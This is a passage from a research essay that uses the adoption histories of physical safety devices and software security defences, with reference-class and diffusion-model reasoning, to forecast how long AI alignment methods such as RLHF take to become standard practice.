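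The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced two days before the final deadline that train control was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents it had investigated since Darien that train control could have prevented. Full operation came 50 years after the NTSB's first request, 32 years after the freight railroads' tests and 12 years after the law. The 12 years after the law are perhaps the most instructive, because by then nobody was still arguing about whether to install the system.

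### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver hasn't. It became common without a mandate. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, carmakers introduced it in the United States in model year 2006, and by model year 2015 it was standard on only 6% of vehicle series and optional on another 33%. By model year 2023 it was standard on 78%.

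In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all their US vehicles by 2022. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, reports that all 20 were equipping at least 95% of their vehicles with it by the end of 2023. The 78% figure is lower because it is the share of vehicle series that had the feature as standard equipment, not the share of vehicles sold with it.

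The pledge probably helped, but the technology was already spreading. Carmakers offered it on more than a third of vehicle series before they made the pledge, and they are unlikely to have promised something they expected to be ruinous. The rise from 6% to 78% in eight years was about as fast as the spread of stability control under a mandate. Voluntary coordination may work nearly as well as a legal requirement when a feature is cheap and works in each car regardless of whether other cars have it.

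Among all registered vehicles, only an estimated 28% had emergency braking in 2023. The Institute predicts that 95% will have it by 2045, 39 years after it was introduced.

The mandate has turned out to be harder than the pledge. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. The president of the Institute, David Harkey, told Carrier Management (2024) that such a long wait was unnecessary. Carmakers objected that the requirements were too strict. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list the main ones:

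- A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.
- It must brake automatically at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour for an imminent collision with a vehicle, and up to 45 for a pedestrian.

The carmakers' trade association sued over the automatic emergency braking rule in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to September 2031. Administrator Jonathan Morrison said in Land Line's *NHTSA* that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". That article describes the extension as settled, but CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) shows that it is a proposal, so the 2029 deadline stands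 until NHTSA adopts a change. CollisionWeek also reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, while NHTSA points to tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light.

Morrison also said that emergency braking is already standard on almost all new light vehicles. Both of his statements can be true, because "emergency braking" covers systems of very different quality. Systems that soften a collision in daylight became standard within 17 years of the first sale, but systems that prevent a collision at 62 miles per hour and brake for pedestrians at night are still not standard after 20. A forecaster has to decide how well a technology must work before its adoption counts, because a technology that seems fully adopted may not be under a stricter requirement.

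### Permissive action links

By the usual account, permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, were adopted because of a congressional visit rather than an accident. In December 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by a single American sentry. Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, soon had a coded lock to demonstrate. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

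No other case moved so quickly from demonstration to mandate. The obvious explanation is that few people made the decisions. The federal government owned the weapons, paid for the laboratory and commanded most of the users, so nobody had to persuade customers or wait for competitors. The lock was also a small addition to an existing product, and it had to be fitted to thousands of weapons, compared with millions of cars.

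The speed of adoption also depends on the choice of end point here. Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe, where the worry was that an ally or a rogue officer might seize one. The Navy maintained that its submarines were secure and might have to fire when communications had failed, and its submarine missiles had no comparable lock until the 1990s. If adoption means locks on every part of the American arsenal, it took more than 30 years, even with one president in charge. Central control shortened the wait where the president was willing to overrule the users, but successive presidents were unwilling to overrule the Navy on its missiles.

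### When accidents and mandates shortened the wait

Six of the ten cases have a clear date on which Congress or a regulator decided to require the technology in roughly its final form. Splitting the wait at that date, in years, shows how much of it came before the decision:

| Technology | Demonstration to decision | Decision to final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Railway air brake | 24 | 7 |
| Airbag | 23 | 6 |
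| Positive train control | 20 | 12 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 18, from first sale | 5, if 2029 holds |
| Airborne collision avoidance | 6 | 6 |
| Ground proximity warning | 4 | 1 |

In total, these cases took 95 years to reach a decision and another 37 to reach the deadline, so about 72% of the time passed before the decision. Deadlines also tend to slip, so a forecast that assumes a statutory deadline will be met will usually be too early. The air brake deadline slipped by more than two years, the collision avoidance deadline by two, and the train control deadline by five. The emergency braking deadline may also slip by two.

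Accidents led regulators to require a safety device sooner when a working, affordable one was already available. On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. That month, the Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to install ground proximity warning systems within about a year. Some airlines had already installed them, so the agency knew that they worked and roughly what they cost.

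Accidents sped up adoption much less when the technology was not ready. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, research on collision avoidance expanded, but early systems gave too many false alarms. Congress acted only after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986. By then, a usable system had flown on airliners. The mandate took effect 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision. Train control was ready enough by the late 1980s, but it remained too expensive through two more decades of crashes.

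Accidents that kill people one at a time seem to have even less effect. Overturning tractors killed farmers in both Sweden and the United States. Sweden required rollover protection on new tractors in 1959. The United States followed 17 years later, but only for tractors driven by employees, which left out many family farms. American manufacturers made rollover frames standard in 1985 under a voluntary agreement. The device was essentially the same in both countries, so adoption times for one technology can differ between countries as much as they differ between many of the technologies in the table.

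Mines were using the miner's lamp within months of its invention, 56 years before the law required it, so the mandate cannot have sped up first deployment. An accident did hasten the invention, since an explosion at Felling colliery in 1812 led local campaigners to ask the chemist Humphry Davy for help. The lamp did not make mining safe as quickly as the campaigners had hoped, because owners used it to work seams that had previously been too gassy to enter.

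Mandates seem to have helped most where a technology was of little use until others had it too. Railroads constantly exchanged freight cars, and an air brake on one car was of limited value if the rest of the train lacked them. Each railroad therefore had a reason to wait for the others. Passenger trains, which a single company could fully equip, got air brakes much earlier. Train control posed the same problem on shared track. Emergency braking protects a car even if other cars lack it, which may be why 20 carmakers could nearly complete its adoption through a voluntary commitment.

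## Which past cases are comparable to alignment methods

The eight physical technologies with dates for every stage took a median of 18 years to get from a working demonstration to standard practice. A forecaster who expects the next alignment method to take about as long relies on the second premise, that these cases resemble alignment methods in the respects that set the lag. This is hard to establish because an alignment method is not only a safety technology but also software and an industrial process, and forecasts based on the history of either might give quite different lags.

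### The reference class problem

Philosophers have known about this difficulty since at least 1876, when the logician John Venn pointed out that every individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He gave the example of estimating how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, was to reach sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with consumption die at different rates, and Smith belongs to both groups, so the estimate depends on which group's rate is used.

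Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, this works well if there are good records of such men. If there are only separate records for Englishmen aged fifty and for consumptives of all nations, the rule cannot choose between the two classes because neither contains the other.

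The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that this problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines probability as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason for holding one degree of belief rather than another, and the reason is often a frequency in some class. Hájek suggested treating all probabilities as conditional. Smith then has one chance of survival given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has consumption, and the two don't conflict. But an insurer still has to decide which one to use when pricing his policy.

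An insurer with data on thousands of customers can try several ways of grouping them and keep the one that predicts deaths best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the reference class problem across many such predictions, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Forecasting the adoption of one new alignment method is an individual case.

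The obvious reference class for Kahneman's curriculum team was other teams writing curricula. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he said he thought the choice was harder for films. A studio could compare a director's new film with the same director's earlier films or with similar films by other people. Project managers use reference classes routinely, but *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* still describes the definition of similarity as a foundational question that needs more attention.

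### The dispute over the "outside view"

AI forecasters have also argued about this, using the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that they drop the term. He had heard people apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a supposed bias and dismissing claims that sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried mainly that the good evidence for reference class forecasting made the other methods seem credible too. He liked reference classes, and wanted people to name their method so that others could ask which class they had chosen and why.

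Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that changing the vocabulary would help. In a comment on the post, he predicted that people would keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted and would dismiss anyone who objected as relying on the inside view. *The Outside View's Domain*, an earlier dialogue, makes fun of the same habit. In it, Plato argues that life and death must generate each other because sleeping and waking do. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato answers that researchers have found that the outside view predicts better.

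Yudkowsky also proposed a test, under which a forecaster is only drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. In his view, the experiments that favour the outside view concern cases that come from the same source, such as predicting how late someone will get their Christmas presents this year from how late they were in previous years.

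Another commenter replied that people choose reference classes reasonably well in practice. Forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments could have used many different classes for any political question and had no clear rule for picking one, but this did not seem to ruin their forecasts. The commenter conceded that the problem might be far worse elsewhere. It is probably worse for adoption lags, because tournament forecasters answer many questions and soon learn which answers were wrong, while someone forecasting the uptake of alignment methods may see only a few outcomes in a decade.

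Later reviewers of the post wanted to keep the term. One found it useful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning based on mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. Another argued that misuse is a poor reason to give up a word, and would have preferred a suggestion to ask people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this milder suggestion very sensible but stood by his original proposal.

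I doubt either version would stop people from choosing a convenient class. A better safeguard is to write down the features that make a case comparable before looking up any adoption lags, though someone who already knows the lags can't do this honestly.

### Choosing by cause instead of by label

A forecaster should compare alignment methods with past technologies whose adoption was delayed by the same causes. Two technologies can both be called safety technologies and have no cause of delay in common. Adoption time also doesn't depend on design alone, since tractor rollover protection spread at different speeds in Sweden and the United States.

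The philosopher James Franklin has proposed treating a feature as relevant if the data show that the outcome varies with it. House prices vary with the number of bathrooms but not with the colour of the owner's eyes, so a valuer should compare houses with similar numbers of bathrooms. The ideal reference class contains every case that shares all the relevant features.

This works for houses because there are thousands of sales, but eight adoption lags are too few. Four of them were short and four were long. There are 70 ways to choose four cases out of eight, and two of these separate the fast cases from the slow ones perfectly, so a meaningless feature that exactly four cases share has about a 3% chance of looking like a perfect explanation. A forecaster who tried 20 such independent features would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one that looked perfect. Evidence that a feature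 matters therefore has to come from outside these eight lags.

Economists who study how firms copy each other can supply some of it. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, examined how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve important innovations. In his model, a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation if many of its competitors already have it, if it is profitable and if it needs little investment. The result is the logistic diffusion curve, with a steepness of roughly

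r = a + bπ − cS,

where π is the innovation's profitability, S is the size of the investment and a is a baseline that differs between industries. Both b and c are positive, so profitable innovations spread faster and expensive ones more slowly.

Mansfield found the data quite consistent with the model, but he had to estimate four baselines and two slopes from only twelve innovations, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it appears. His later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, gives better support, reporting that these variables, together with others such as the number of firms and their research spending, explained much of the variation in many industries and several countries. It generally took more than ten years from the first commercial use of an important new technique for all the major firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing to begin using it. Since even profitable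 machines spread slowly, 18 years for a safety device seems less surprising.

The review also covers a study of how long competitors would need to copy 48 new products. On average, copying took about 70% as long as the original development, but for about half the products it took either less than 40% or more than 100% as long. Firms in the same few industries can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they could follow a competitor, even before they decide whether to.

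Six features seem likely to affect the lag of a safety technology:

- The number of decision-makers. Fewer people have to agree when there are few makers, though one refusal then has a larger effect.
- The cost in money or performance. Mansfield's results support this feature most directly, and the alignment tax is the equivalent for AI.
- Who bears the harm. If the victims are outsiders, neither the maker nor its customers gain much by protecting them.
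- How visible the benefit is. Customers are more willing to pay for something they notice every day than for protection from a rare accident.
- Whether old units must be replaced or altered. Makers can change their next product much more easily than products already in use.
- Whether a mandate is needed. Politicians and regulators then have to act, and in the physical cases most of the wait came before they did.

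Mansfield adds that diffusion is slower when users need new kinds of knowledge or several organisations have to coordinate. This fits positive train control, which had to work across railroads. But he mostly studied innovations that firms adopted to make money, so his work offers little evidence on harm to outsiders or on mandates. The evidence that those two features matter comes mainly from the physical cases, so using the features to choose among the same cases is partly circular.

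A technology usually needs a mandate because it is expensive, protects outsiders or has no visible benefit. Treating the need for a mandate as a separate feature therefore counts some causes twice. A forecaster also has to guess in advance whether a mandate will be needed.

### Scoring five cases and one alignment method

The table applies these features to five of the physical cases and to RLHF.

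| Technology | Few decision-makers | Cheap | Protects outsiders | Benefit noticed in daily use | Old units can stay as they are | Spreads without a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point seat belt | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Airbag | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ground proximity warning | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Positive train control | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
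| Permissive action links | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. Train control mainly protects passengers and crew, but it gets a Yes for outsiders because leaking freight can kill people near the track. RLHF counts as cheap because Leike's cost estimate for InstructGPT was modest, and it gets a Yes for old units because developers can update a hosted model centrally.

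Counting the features on which two technologies have the same answer gives a crude measure of similarity, but it is enough to apply Yudkowsky's test. On average, a pair of physical cases agrees on 3.6 of the six features, while RLHF and a physical case agree on only 2.0. RLHF therefore fails the test, and forecasting its uptake from these five cases would have been drawing an analogy. Changing train control's debatable Yes to a No would widen the gap, with averages of 3.8 and 1.8.

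RLHF fails the test mainly because it differs from all five cases on two features: customers notice its effects in every answer, and developers adopted it without a mandate. Many other alignment methods lack these advantages. For example, a monitor that checks whether a model is deceiving its users would be cheap, protect outsiders and need no changes to old units, but customers would rarely notice it. If developers also installed it only when the law required it, it would match the physical cases on an average of 4.0 features and pass the test. If they installed it without a mandate, the average would fall to 3.0 and it would fail.

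The physical cases are therefore probably a better guide to alignment methods that customers don't notice. The adoption of these methods is also most in doubt, since developers have commercial reasons to adopt methods that customers do notice, such as RLHF.

Even for such a monitor, the forecast depends on which resemblance the forecaster thinks matters most. The next table draws three classes from the same five cases. The first two use features from the list. The third uses a seventh feature, that competing companies had to install the technology. This is also true of AI, but it excludes the government's nuclear locks. The medians again use the midpoint of a range.

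| Class | Members, with years from demonstration to standard practice | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap technologies | Permissive action links (4), ground proximity warning (5), seat belt (9 to 14) | 5 years |
| Few decision-makers | Permissive action links (4), seat belt (9 to 14), airbag (24) | About 12 years |
| Competing companies | Ground proximity warning (5), seat belt (9 to 14), airbag (24), positive train control (30 to 32) | About 18 years |

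The monitor belongs to all three classes, and a forecaster could defend using any of them. Someone worried about slow adoption could choose competing companies and get a forecast of 18 years, while an optimist could choose cheap technologies and get 5. Following Reichenbach and requiring all three features leaves only the seat belt, and a single case is a weak basis for an outside view.

Adding the other three fully dated cases makes the classes' medians differ even more. Tractor rollover protection belongs in the class with few decision-makers and raises its median to about 18 years. The air brake, collision avoidance and rollover protection all belong in the class with competing companies and raise its median to 24 years. The median for cheap technologies stays at 5 years, or rises to about 8 if collision avoidance counts as cheap.

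Without any adjustment for the speed of AI, all three median lags are too long for a funder who expects dangerous systems in four years, so that funder's decision doesn't depend on which class is chosen. A funder with ten years would have to decide how much weight to give cost, because the median for the cheap technologies is short enough and the other two are not. The second premise is only partly true. Some past cases resemble some alignment methods, but the lags predicted from them differ by a factor of three or more.

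### How accurate forecasts by analogy have been

A forecaster who can't find a proper reference class may still do better with analogies than without them. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested this on eight conflicts, in which experts had to predict what the parties would decide. Some experts simply used their judgment. Others followed a procedure:

1. List as many similar past conflicts as possible.
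2. Rate how similar each one is to the conflict in question.
3. Match the outcome of each past conflict to one of the possible outcomes of the new one.

An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not adjust it to suit their intuitions. Forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and unaided forecasts 32%. Innovations-report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, which describes a companion study by the same researchers, gives 28% as the accuracy of guessing.

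Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may simply have known more, or had easier conflicts to predict. Few people who forecast AI have direct experience of getting a safety device into cars or aircraft, so a former transport regulator might be useful to ask. Working together did not make the experts more accurate. The experts also chose between a few possible decisions, which is easier to get exactly right than a date.

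Using more cases seems to improve forecasts. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests. In the first, on private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies performed better than a few that the decision-maker already knew. In the second, on film revenue, they gave more weight to the most similar films in the reference class, and this produced better forecasts than regression models did.

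McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. A group forecast the return on an investment from its details, with a median answer of about 50%. The group then compared it with other investments and saw that this was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The article presents the lower figure as more accurate but doesn't give the investment's final return. It also mentions research in which using the correct reference class cut errors by 70%, but forecasters often find out which class was correct only after the event.

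A less favourable test is closer to the subject of adoption. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) used American sales records for 23 consumer electronics products launched before 1995, such as camcorders and fax machines, to forecast sales of 21 launched afterwards, such as digital cameras and DVD players. It excluded all sales of the older products after 1995, so the forecasts relied only on what a company could have known at the time. It checked the methods against 210 annual sales figures, while some earlier studies had used as few as two or five.

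The forecasts used the Bass model, a common description of how new products spread:

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y).

Here Y is the number of people who have adopted so far and m is the number who eventually will. The coefficient p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence them. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve with steepness q. The forecaster estimates p and q from an older product and assumes the new one will have the same values.

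All four methods in the test, and their variants, tended to produce large percentage errors. Averaging several analogies gave better forecasts than relying on the single most similar product, but using more than five or six added little. Taking average values of p and q from published studies worked worse than estimating them from the sales records.

These results are discouraging for forecasts about alignment methods. A fax machine and a DVD player are much more alike than an air brake and a language model, since both are household or office electronics sold in the same country about a decade apart. If analogies between such similar products give large errors, analogies across industries and centuries are unlikely to do better. But Goodwin and colleagues note that annual sales are harder to forecast than adoption, because sales include replacements and second purchases. Forecasting roughly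 when most developers will use a method is an easier task.

Most researchers who use the Bass model take only p and q from analogies, and estimate m from surveys, population data or managers' judgment. A forecaster of alignment methods could similarly use past cases to estimate the speed of adoption, and separate evidence to estimate whether developers will adopt the method at all. The physical cases are no help with the second estimate, because all ten technologies eventually spread.

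Goodwin and colleagues also note that in fast-moving markets, a recent analogy reflects current conditions but has a short history, while an older one has a complete history that may no longer be relevant. Choosing between train control and RLHF as a guide presents the same problem. People also tend to choose analogies that are recent, easy to recall or only superficially similar. A later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014), concluded that forecasters should put formal models at the core of the process instead of unstructured judgment.

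Together, the studies support using about half a dozen cases and giving the most similar ones more weight. The five scored cases have a mean lag of about 15 years. Weighting each case by the number of features it shares with the monitor that needs a mandate lowers the mean to 14 years. Counting only cost and the number of decision-makers lowers the weighted mean to 10 years. A forecaster should therefore spend more effort working out which features matter than refining the weights.

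## Software security defences as a closer comparison

None of the cases so far is a software defence, although software has several advantages that alignment methods share. Once written, a software defence costs almost nothing to copy. A few vendors choose it on behalf of many users, so when Google turns on a protection in Chrome, more than a billion people get it without having to choose it. Updates also reach copies already in use, whereas a carmaker can't send stability control to a car it sold last year. The main drawback is that a defence can make programs run more slowly or stop working with other software. The slowdown is close to what Leike called the performance tax.

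The comparison is far from exact. A company can copy a monitor easily, but it has to repeat a training method for every new model, with fresh data and computing. A security defence is meant to leave a program's normal behaviour unchanged, while an alignment method changes what the product does, and customers may like or dislike the change. Many internet defences also work only if both ends of a connection support them. An alignment method usually works inside one developer's model, so it should spread faster than those defences in this respect.

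Updates don't reach all software either. *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (2022) examined the small computers inside other products and found that many lack standard memory protections, partly because vendors use old build tools and keep reusing code they compiled years ago. Updates to an AI model likewise don't reach every copy that people have downloaded to their own machines.

### Seven defences and their dates

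- Stack canaries stop an attacker from taking over a program by writing past the end of a block of memory.
- Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes it hard for an attacker to predict where a program's code and data sit in memory.
- Control-flow integrity (CFI) keeps an attacker from diverting a program to instructions that it should not run at that point.
- HTTPS encrypts web traffic so that nobody else on the network can read or alter it.
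- TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that HTTPS uses, protects connections from the weaknesses of older ciphers.
- Rust, a memory-safe programming language, prevents most memory errors from getting into a program in the first place.
- Post-quantum key exchange protects traffic that someone records today from a quantum computer built later.

| Defence | Working demonstration | First deployment | Standard practice |
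|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 1998 | About 1999 | 2004 to 2006 |
| ASLR | 2001 | 2003 | 2007 to 2011 |
| CFI | 2005 | 2014 | About 2018 |
| HTTPS | 1995 | 1995 | 2016 |
| TLS 1.3 | 2016 | 2016 | 2020 to 2021 |
| Rust | 2012 | 2016 | Not yet |
| Post-quantum key exchange | 2016 | 2022 | 2025 |

The three web defences count as standard practice once they cover half of page loads, connections or traffic, because website operators had to act as well as browser makers. Rust would count once most operating system makers write most of their low-level code in a memory-safe language. Published measurements support the 2016 date for HTTPS and the dates for post-quantum key exchange. The other dates are commonly cited but still need checking. The date for CFI is also a judgement, since Microsoft, Google and Apple shipped different versions of it.

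The table has no column for mandates because no general law requires software makers to use any of the seven defences by name. The US government required HTTPS by the end of 2016, but only on its own public websites. All seven are therefore censored cases for the third interval.

### HTTPS before and after free certificates

To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation vouches for the site's identity. For most of HTTPS's first two decades, certificates usually cost money, and someone had to install and renew them by hand. Encryption had come to need little computing power well before that changed. Google said in 2010 that encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on the servers that ran Gmail.

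Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, says it began offering free certificates in 2014 (Cloudflare, 2026). Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of Chrome page visits that used HTTPS at around 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020. On desktop computers, the share had passed half by November 2016 (Google, 2016).

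A logistic curve that rises from the middle of the 2015 range to 97% in five years has a steepness of about 0.8 per year. On that curve, HTTPS would have been at 1% in 2010, when it was 15 years old, so a single logistic curve starting in 1995 fits badly. Most of the 21-year lag came before conditions changed, and HTTPS spread quickly once they had.

Free certificates were only part of the reason encryption spread. Cloudflare also mentions Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance, after which internet companies became much keener on encryption. The two changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

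Growth in HTTPS use has largely stalled since 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, for which certificates are still complicated to get. On Linux, leaving out private sites raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97%. *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives an HTTPS share of 98.6% for human traffic on Cloudflare's network in mid-2026, but only 87.8% for bots. Google planned to have Chrome ask permission before a user's first visit to a public site without HTTPS, starting with version 154 in October 2026.

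### Faster and slower upgrades to the same connections

TLS 1.3 was adopted much faster. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, published it in August 2018. A year later, major browsers were using it for 27–30% of their connections, according to the IETF's *TLS 1.3* (2019). It was used more in its first five months as a standard than its predecessor, TLS 1.2, was in its first five years.

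Engineers had tested draft versions of TLS 1.3 on live traffic, and the main software libraries added support quickly. The new version also made connections faster. On Apple's mobile devices, TLS 1.3 connections were twice as likely to be ready in under a tenth of a second as those using the previous version. *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) relays Cloudflare's measurements, in which 72.7% of requests used TLS 1.3 and another 21.2% used QUIC, a newer transport protocol with TLS 1.3 built in.

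Post-quantum key exchange also takes little computing time, but its adoption took longer. Google first tried it in Chrome in July 2016. In a larger experiment in 2018, a small but significant share of connections failed. The new keys made the browser's opening message too long for a single network packet, and some equipment along the way could handle the message only if it fit in one. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that Chrome would probably have started the rollout five years earlier without such problems.

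Chrome turned on post-quantum encryption by default for desktop users in March 2024, five months before the US standards agency NIST published the final standard. By late October 2025 it protected more than half of the human traffic to Cloudflare, and by April 2026 more than 65%. The share of all traffic, including bots, was 57.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

The servers that Cloudflare's customers run behind its network have been slower to adopt post-quantum key exchange. Only 11.9% of them supported it in the same quarter, up from 4.9% a year earlier. A few browser makers could switch most of the public to it, but thousands of server operators each had to install software.

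Post-quantum certificates, which prevent anyone with a quantum computer from impersonating a website, have been adopted more slowly than post-quantum key exchange, although many of the same companies are involved. NIST published standards for both in August 2024. Fourteen months later, post-quantum key exchange covered half of human traffic, but no public post-quantum certificates were in use. Certificate authorities need new hardware and audits, browsers have to agree on rules, and most servers will need an old certificate alongside the new one. The switch is also less urgent, because a forged certificate is a danger only once a suitable quantum computer exists. In April 2026, after research suggested that such a computer might arrive sooner than expected, Cloudflare set a target of 2029 for completing both changes.

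### A defence that saves time

Memory-safe languages are unusual among security defences because they can save their users work. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compared changes that Google's Android engineers wrote in Rust and C++. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25% less time in review. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

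The comparison comes from the team that promotes Rust within Android, and engineers may have chosen Rust for the parts where it was easiest to use. But the two groups of engineers overlapped considerably, and the results had held since 2023, so at least some of the saving is probably real.

Even with these advantages, Rust only slightly overtook C++ in net new lines of Android code in 2025, nine years after it first shipped in the Firefox browser. Rewriting old code is expensive, so companies mostly use a new language for new code. Security can still improve without a full rewrite. Memory errors fell below 20% of Android's security flaws for the first time in 2025, although plenty of old C and C++ was still in place.

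### How much slowdown vendors will accept

Why do so many software defences go unused? Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, tried to answer this for protections against memory corruption. They concluded that techniques with an overhead (the extra running time that a defence adds) above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%. Their comparison covers 14 techniques:

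| Techniques | Average overhead | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only code, non-executable data, ASLR for libraries, stack canaries | 0% | Yes |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of return addresses) | 5% | No |
| ASLR for whole programs on 32-bit processors, write integrity testing | 10% | No |
| Data space randomisation, two forms of CFI | 15–21% | No |
| Four stricter checks on the use of memory | 60–116% | No |

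The table suggests a stricter limit than 10%. Every technique in use had an average overhead of about zero, so any cut-off between 0% and 5% separates the two groups perfectly. But the figures are rough, because they mostly come from the techniques' own developers, who used different machines and test programs.

Nine of the ten unused techniques also had compatibility problems, so the table can't isolate the effect of overhead on adoption. Szekeres and colleagues considered the overhead of write integrity testing and CFI fairly low, and blamed compatibility for their lack of adoption. Their best evidence for a limit on the overhead vendors would accept is ASLR, because vendors could choose how much of it to use. Most Linux distributions randomised the position of shared libraries, which added no overhead, but left the main program at a fixed address because randomising that too added about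 10% overhead on 32-bit processors.

Later history fits the 10% limit reasonably well. Randomising the main program slowed it less on newer 64-bit processors, and several major Linux distributions turned this on by default between about 2015 and 2017. The original form of CFI had an average overhead of 16%, while the forms that companies shipped from 2014 onwards check less and usually have an overhead of a few percent at most. The survey *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016) still used the 10% and 5% limits to judge which versions were likely to be widely adopted. Shadow stacks came into use after Intel built support for them into its processors in 2020.

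Developers use defences with higher overhead in testing. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) measured an overhead of 106% on one test program for AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches memory errors. Developers run it widely before release but rarely leave it on in finished products. An alignment method with high overhead might similarly become common in pre-release checks of models long before anyone runs it on every customer's request.

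Low overhead has not guaranteed quick adoption. HTTPS, post-quantum key exchange and Rust all had low overhead, but certificates, incompatible equipment and old code delayed their adoption for years. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) calls overhead the most significant obstacle to software-based memory protection in production, but also says that the engineering effort of integration often decides whether a system adopts a defence. A forecaster can use the 10% limit to rule out early adoption of a method with high overhead, but not to predict when a method with low overhead will be adopted.

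The limit also seems to apply to each defence separately, although users face the combined overhead of all of them. In *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, five standard protections together made test programs 10.9% slower and 17.3% larger. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* found that the overhead of a combination can't be predicted from the overheads of its parts. Even if overheads just compounded, four alignment methods at 3% each would add almost 13% in total, and a developer might refuse the fourth because of that total.

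Leike guessed that a performance tax of 10% might be prohibitive for an AI developer, which matches the software limit. Both figures measure the extra computation needed to get the same result. But Leike was judging incentives without a record of which methods developers had rejected, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Tice and colleagues measured a 4-point loss on capability tests, which is harder to compare because a forecaster would first need to know how much extra computation would recover those points.

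Part of the resistance to slower software may be irrational. Regehr suggests in *Memory Safe C/C++* that people sometimes treat a slowdown as worse than the vulnerabilities a defence would prevent, because the slowdown comes first and the harm from the vulnerabilities comes later. An alignment method likewise slows a product down at once and may prevent harm only years later. If Regehr is right, showing developers that a method's benefits outweigh the slowdown may not persuade them to adopt it.

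### Which stages are faster in software

Applying the dating rule to the seven defences gives these intervals in years, with minimums where a defence has not yet reached the end point:

| Defence | Demonstration to first deployment | First deployment to standard practice | Demonstration to mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 1 | 5 to 7 | At least 28 |
| ASLR | 2 | 4 to 8 | At least 25 |
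| CFI | 9 | 4 | At least 21 |
| HTTPS | Under 1 | 21 | At least 31 |
| TLS 1.3 | Under 1 | 4 to 5 | At least 10 |
| Rust | 4 | At least 10 | At least 14 |
| Post-quantum key exchange | 6 | 3 | At least 10 |

The next table compares them with the physical technologies, again using the midpoint of each range.

| Interval | Physical median | Software median | Physical range | Software range |
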